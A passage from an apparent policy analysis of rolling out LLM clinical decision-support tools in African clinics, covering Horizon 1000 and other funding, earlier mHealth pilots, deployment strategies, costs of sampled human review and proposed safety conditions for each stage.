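Horizon 1000 is the plan aimed most directly at primary care. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million to the pilot, which should reach 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 20 January 2026). That is $50,000 per clinic, though part of it will come as technology and technical support instead of cash. The pilot starts in Rwanda. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow.

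The first step covers far fewer than 1,000 clinics. Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics* puts the number at more than 50 facilities. As of early December 2026, neither partner appears to have published how many clinics were using a tool. The reach of electronic records will also limit the pace. Rwanda's system, eBuzima, runs in about 70% of the country's roughly 500 health centres, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools*. A tool like AI Consult works from the electronic record, so it could run in about 350 of them.

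On 17 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government covering health, education and the public sector. The company will support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal deaths. Government software developers will get training, usage credits and access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic does not say how much money or how many clinics are involved. It lists health workers among those who should learn to use AI safely, whereas *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, mentions only educators and public servants. Nurses in state clinics may count as public servants, but neither side has published how many it will train.

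Most of the known money involves the Gates Foundation. It has a joint commitment with Anthropic, to which the foundation brings grants and programme design and the company brings usage credits and technical staff, according to Quartz (2026). allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) describes the foundation's wider plans, and Gioino (2026), in *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*, covers a Nigerian project with the mobile network operator MTN. The amounts may overlap, so they can't be added together:

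| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000 | January 2026 | $50 million, to 2028 | 1,000 African clinics |
| Gates Foundation and Anthropic | May 2026 | $200 million over four years | Health (the largest part), education and economic mobility, in the US and abroad |
| Gates Foundation's AI spending | September 2026 | At least $1 billion over two years | 40% health, 40% education, 10% farming, 10% digital foundations such as datasets |
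| Gates Foundation and MTN | September 2026 | $25 million over four years | AI tools, phones and connectivity for 500,000 Nigerian women by 2030 |

The partners do not appear to have published how much of Horizon 1000 or of the two larger commitments will go to training health workers or evaluating tools. Anthropic and the foundation do plan benchmarks and evaluation frameworks for healthcare tasks, which will help ministries compare models but can't be used to measure how nurses use the models' advice.

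Ghana is still planning its use of AI in healthcare. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the health ministry and the Ghana Health Service are reviewing their digital health policy and strategy to include AI, with help from WHO and the UN Development Programme. The current strategy ends in 2027, so its replacement will probably matter more.

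### Earlier pilots and Uganda's pause

African ministries have already dealt with one wave of donor-funded health technology. In the late 2000s, charities and researchers started many small projects that used mobile phones to remind patients of appointments, collect data or advise health workers. Most stayed small, a pattern that people in the field came to call "pilotitis". *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson et al., 2013) reports that about 23 of 36 such projects in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage.

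In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry told its partners to halt electronic and mobile health projects until it had approved them. It wanted projects to fit the national information system instead of each collecting its own data. The ministry did not publish a national eHealth policy until 2016, but some systems grew in the meantime. One was mTrac, which health workers use to report disease cases and medicine stocks by text message, and which spread nationwide with the backing of the ministry and UNICEF.

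Nobody can tell from one country how much the pause contributed to this. Uganda's case does show that a ministry can assert control before it has a finished policy. If Uganda had allowed nothing until the policy was ready, it would have waited four years.

### The case for building first

Living Goods, a non-profit that supports community health workers, and the aid organisation CARE want governments to fund data, standards and governance before AI for community health expands nationwide. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* on the briefing they published on 16 November, which grew out of a meeting at WHO's annual assembly.

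Their argument is largely about money. Donors like to pay for pilots, but a tool lasts only if someone also pays to connect it to other systems, host it, maintain it, support its users and oversee it. Otherwise it stays an isolated project and the money is wasted. Living Goods and CARE add that in many places better supervision, reliable medicine supplies and more investment in staff would help patients more than AI would. This is plausible, since a correct recommendation from AI Consult won't help a patient who can't get the medicine.

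Others with a stake in AI make parts of the same argument. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, a large funder of work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, warns that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack power. He also thinks it is easier to develop tools than to develop people "who can actually use them", according to Cullinan. Mateen's *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* argues that African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on capital. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026).

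The weakest premise is that a country needs all these foundations before it can use any tool widely. Some are necessary. Penda had used electronic records for seven years before it added an LLM, and a clinic with paper records couldn't have used AI Consult. But AI Consult doesn't need to exchange data with other systems to comment on a fever, and the Lesotho blood pressure app worked without an internet connection. Data exchange matters more for finding out afterwards whether the patient went to hospital.

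Some capacity also develops only through use. When clinicians began using Penda's tool, Penda learned that the tool's replies were too slow and that initial training was not enough. A ministry could spend years writing standards and still not discover such problems until clinicians used the tool.

It would also be hard to decide when a country is ready. Nkosi cites an assessment of digital health in 32 African countries, which placed most of them at Phase 3, labelled "established". Leadership and governance tended to score higher than the workforce, which was the weakest area. Kenya rose two phases in one year. It may have improved that quickly, but scores on an index like this probably also rise when a government writes new policies and strategies, which is much faster than training people, so a high score is poor evidence that anyone will notice a wrong dose.

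Staff numbers can also grow quickly. According to Cullinan, Rwanda set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had almost done so after two. However, a newly qualified nurse cannot yet audit an AI tool.

### The case for deploying now

Bill Gates, who chairs the Gates Foundation, made the case for early deployment in Rwanda in July 2026. He argued that AI, if left to the market, will go to rich countries because they have the data centres and customers who can pay. He said Africa should get decision-support tools from the start because its health workers are the most overloaded. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) quotes him as predicting that such tools "will save many, many lives".

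Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, who chairs the Africa HealthTech Summit, is also impatient, and thinks Africans should ask whether they are adopting AI fast enough before they worry about misuse. In allAfrica's *Nsengimana* (2026), he says safety concerns should not stop Africans from building their own tools, though he does not dismiss those concerns. Neither he nor Gates proposes skipping local adaptation, and Gates expects African universities to help fit the tools to local languages and diseases.

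The argument for rolling out AI before capacity is in place rests largely on the failings of current care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of people who die from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries had already reached the health system. Better decisions in clinics could prevent some of those deaths. OpenAI also points out that people are already using chatbots, so a ministry cannot keep AI out of care by withholding an official tool.

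The weakest premise is that the available tools will improve poor care. The Kenyan trial found no clear benefit to patients, and in Nigeria about as many care plans contained errors after LLM advice as before it. Private chatbot use doesn't make up for this weakness in the argument. An official tool would make care safer only if health workers and patients switched to it from private chatbots, and no published study seems to have measured whether they do. A ministry's endorsement might also lead them to trust other chatbots more.

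The case for rollout is much stronger for tools that do work nobody else is available to do. Sands describes mobile clinics that screen Sudanese refugees in Chad for tuberculosis, with AI reading the X-rays because there are no radiologists. The Global Fund has put $170 million into AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years. Sands's claim of a "very significant impact" is a funder's view of its own programme, but without AI nobody would read those X-rays. A laboratory test can check whether a flagged person has tuberculosis, but a nurse who receives written advice about a feverish child has no comparable test for that advice.

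The foundation's leaders are more cautious than its chair's speech might suggest. Its Africa head, Dr Basinga, warned in November against relying too much on AI and against automatically turning to technology for every problem, according to Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that AI efficiencies can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026). If he is right, a ministry that expects AI to replace lost staff is likely to be disappointed.

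### The case for deploying in stages

A ministry could instead start in a few clinics, evaluate the tool and expand only if it passes. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, an opinion piece, argues for caution because celebrating a technology too early can keep it from reaching its potential. Horizon 1000 has the outline of a staged plan, since its partners call it a pilot and Rwanda is beginning with a few dozen facilities. But its public target is the number of clinics reached, and the partners do not appear to have published what result would make them stop.

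Penda's history is the nearest working example of a staged rollout. Penda released a simple version of its tool, audited it, rebuilt it, tested it in half its clinicians' visits and then joined a randomised trial. Its history also shows that the safety check at a given stage can be unreliable. Korom and colleagues write that early analyses gave the quality team confidence to develop the tool further. Those analyses included an in-house audit that found nothing unsafe, but an outside panel's review later called that finding into question.

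Staged rollout depends on getting usable results from each stage before the next begins, and this is its weakest premise. Bilal Mateen estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. A stage of 50 clinics could probably enrol that many patients, but few research teams could follow them all up. A ministry that required proof of better health before every expansion might therefore never expand the rollout.

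A large rollout can help to solve this problem if the ministry chooses the order of clinics by lottery. Clinics can't all start on the same day anyway. If 500 start now and 500 start six months later, researchers can compare their patients in the meantime. Suppose they phone 200 patients from each clinic. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so 200,000 patients provide less information than the number suggests. With a correlation of 0.005 between patients at one clinic, the loss is about half:

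200,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.005) ≈ 100,000

That is slightly more than the 92,000 independent patients needed to detect a one-in-eight reduction in treatment failures. At ten minutes each, the calls would keep about 20 people busy for a year, or more if many patients don't answer.

A national rollout also needs someone willing to stop it. A minister who has promised AI in every clinic, a donor with a target of 1,000 clinics, and researchers who believe in a tool all have reasons to interpret an uncertain result favourably. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world, although the trial he co-authored did not prove that it benefits patients. He may be right that it has an important incremental effect. But a ministry should agree on its stopping rule before it sees the data, and give the decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on expansion.

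### What supervision would cost at 1,000 clinics

Penda's 16 clinics see over 1,000 patients a day. Their electronic medical record system calls the language model at up to five points in a visit and again after edits. Assuming eight calls per visit, the clinics make about 8,000 calls a day. A thousand clinics of the same size would see about 62,500 patients and make about 500,000 calls a day. Checking one call in 1,000 would then mean about 500 reviews a day.

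At five minutes each, 500 reviews take about 42 hours. If a clinician can concentrate on this work for six hours a day, the programme needs seven reviewers on duty. Clinics open every day and a reviewer works about 220 days a year, so the programme would have to employ 12. Adding a senior doctor, a statistician and a software engineer brings the team to 15.

The table compares the cost of this team with that of the LLM in the Kenyan trial, which was 4 US cents per patient. The salaries are assumptions.

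| Cost | Assumption | US cents per patient |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | As in the Kenyan trial | 4 |
| Review by salaried team | 15 people at $30,000 a year | 2 |
| Review at a fee per case | $9.17 each, as in the Rwandan question study | 7 |
| Peer champions | Two hours a week per clinic, at $5 an hour | 2 |
| Longer visits | Three more minutes per patient, at $5 an hour | 25 |

Central review would therefore cost between half and nearly twice as much as the LLM. A salaried team would cost about $450,000 a year. A tenth of Horizon 1000's $50 million would pay for that team for 11 years, so cost is a poor reason not to check a sample.

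Clinicians' time could cost far more than the LLM. In the coached study, visits at Penda took about three minutes longer with the tool. For 62,500 patients a day, that adds up to more than 3,000 hours, or the full working day of about 450 clinicians. The later trial found no difference in median visit length, so the added cost may be close to zero. A ministry short of staff should measure the added time in its first clinics.

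Reviewers could also save time by reading each visit once in full instead of returning to fragments of it. The same 500 calls come from about 62 visits, so at 15 minutes per visit, the daily work falls from 42 hours to about 16. Reviewers learn less from eight calls about one patient than from eight calls about different patients, but reading the whole visit lets them see whether the clinician accepted the advice.

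If one call in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, clinics receive 50 such errors a day, but a team reviewing 500 calls a day sees one only every 20 days on average, by which time there have been about 1,000. Reviewers would do better to take half their sample from riskier cases, such as infants, newly added medicines and red alerts that the clinician overruled. They would also need reports of harm from clinics. The review team could work in a national data centre. Rwanda opened its National Health Intelligence Centre in April, and Nsengimana reports that more than 15 countries are working on similar facilities.

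### Minimum conditions for each stage

No country needs a complete digital health system to try a tool in 50 clinics. It does need people who will notice harm and can act on it. The following conditions are a proposal for an LLM tool that advises clinicians:

| Condition | About 50 clinics | Several hundred clinics | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person who can stop the tool | A senior clinician in each clinic and one official in the ministry | The same, with deputies | The same, with a yearly drill |
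| Sampled review | 10 visits a week per clinic | 2 visits a week per clinic | About 60 visits a day, weighted towards risky cases |
| Tested users | Everyone judges a mix of sound and flawed advice before starting | All new users | All new users, and a yearly retest of a sample |
| A route for reporting harm | A short form for staff and a phone number for patients | A district team compares reports from different clinics | The regulator also receives serious cases |

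The amount of review stays roughly the same throughout the rollout. Reviewers read 500 visits a week when the tool is in fifty clinics, and about 420 a week when they sample nationally. A ministry can therefore hire four or five reviewers at the start and keep them as the tool spreads.

It also needs a rule for when to expand. For example, it might expand if reviewers find harmful advice in fewer than 2% of visits, stay the same size while problems are fixed if they find it in 2% to 5%, and return to a silent trial above 5%. Eight weeks in 50 clinics would provide 4,000 reviewed visits, enough to measure a rate of 2% to within about half a percentage point. Under this rule, the first version of AI Consult, with harmful advice in 7.8% of reviewed visits, would have returned to a silent trial.

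Supporters of faster deployment could fairly object to that result because, in the same visits, clinicians reduced an existing risk more often than they adopted harmful advice. A rule that counts only harm could stop a tool that does more good than harm, so reviewers should record both and rate how serious each is. The ministry could then tolerate more minor errors from a tool that prevents many serious ones, but still suspend it after a single death that its advice probably caused.

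Sampled review has the most direct evidence, because outside reviewers at Penda found harmful advice that the company's own audit had not. The evidence for testing users is indirect. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria found that health workers often followed bad advice or ignored good advice, but no study has shown that a test before deployment protects patients. Penda's incident reports revealed alerts that clinicians had missed or not acted on, which supports having a reporting route. The thresholds and sample sizes are matters of judgement, as is naming one person who can stop the tool, an idea borrowed from trial safety boards.

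The conditions can be less strict for a guided tool that has already improved patients' health in a trial, if it is used in clinics like those in the trial and with similar support. They should be stricter for an LLM that advises lay CHWs or patients directly, since nobody with clinical training checks its answers before treatment. Both kinds of tool also need a regulator's approval where the law requires it.

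A ministry should also know who will pay after the grant ends, because many earlier pilots stopped at that point. For 1,000 clinics of Penda's size, the LLM and the salaried review team would cost about $1.4 million a year. If the partners supply the LLM free until 2028, the ministry should budget that sum for 2029 before any clinic depends on the tool.
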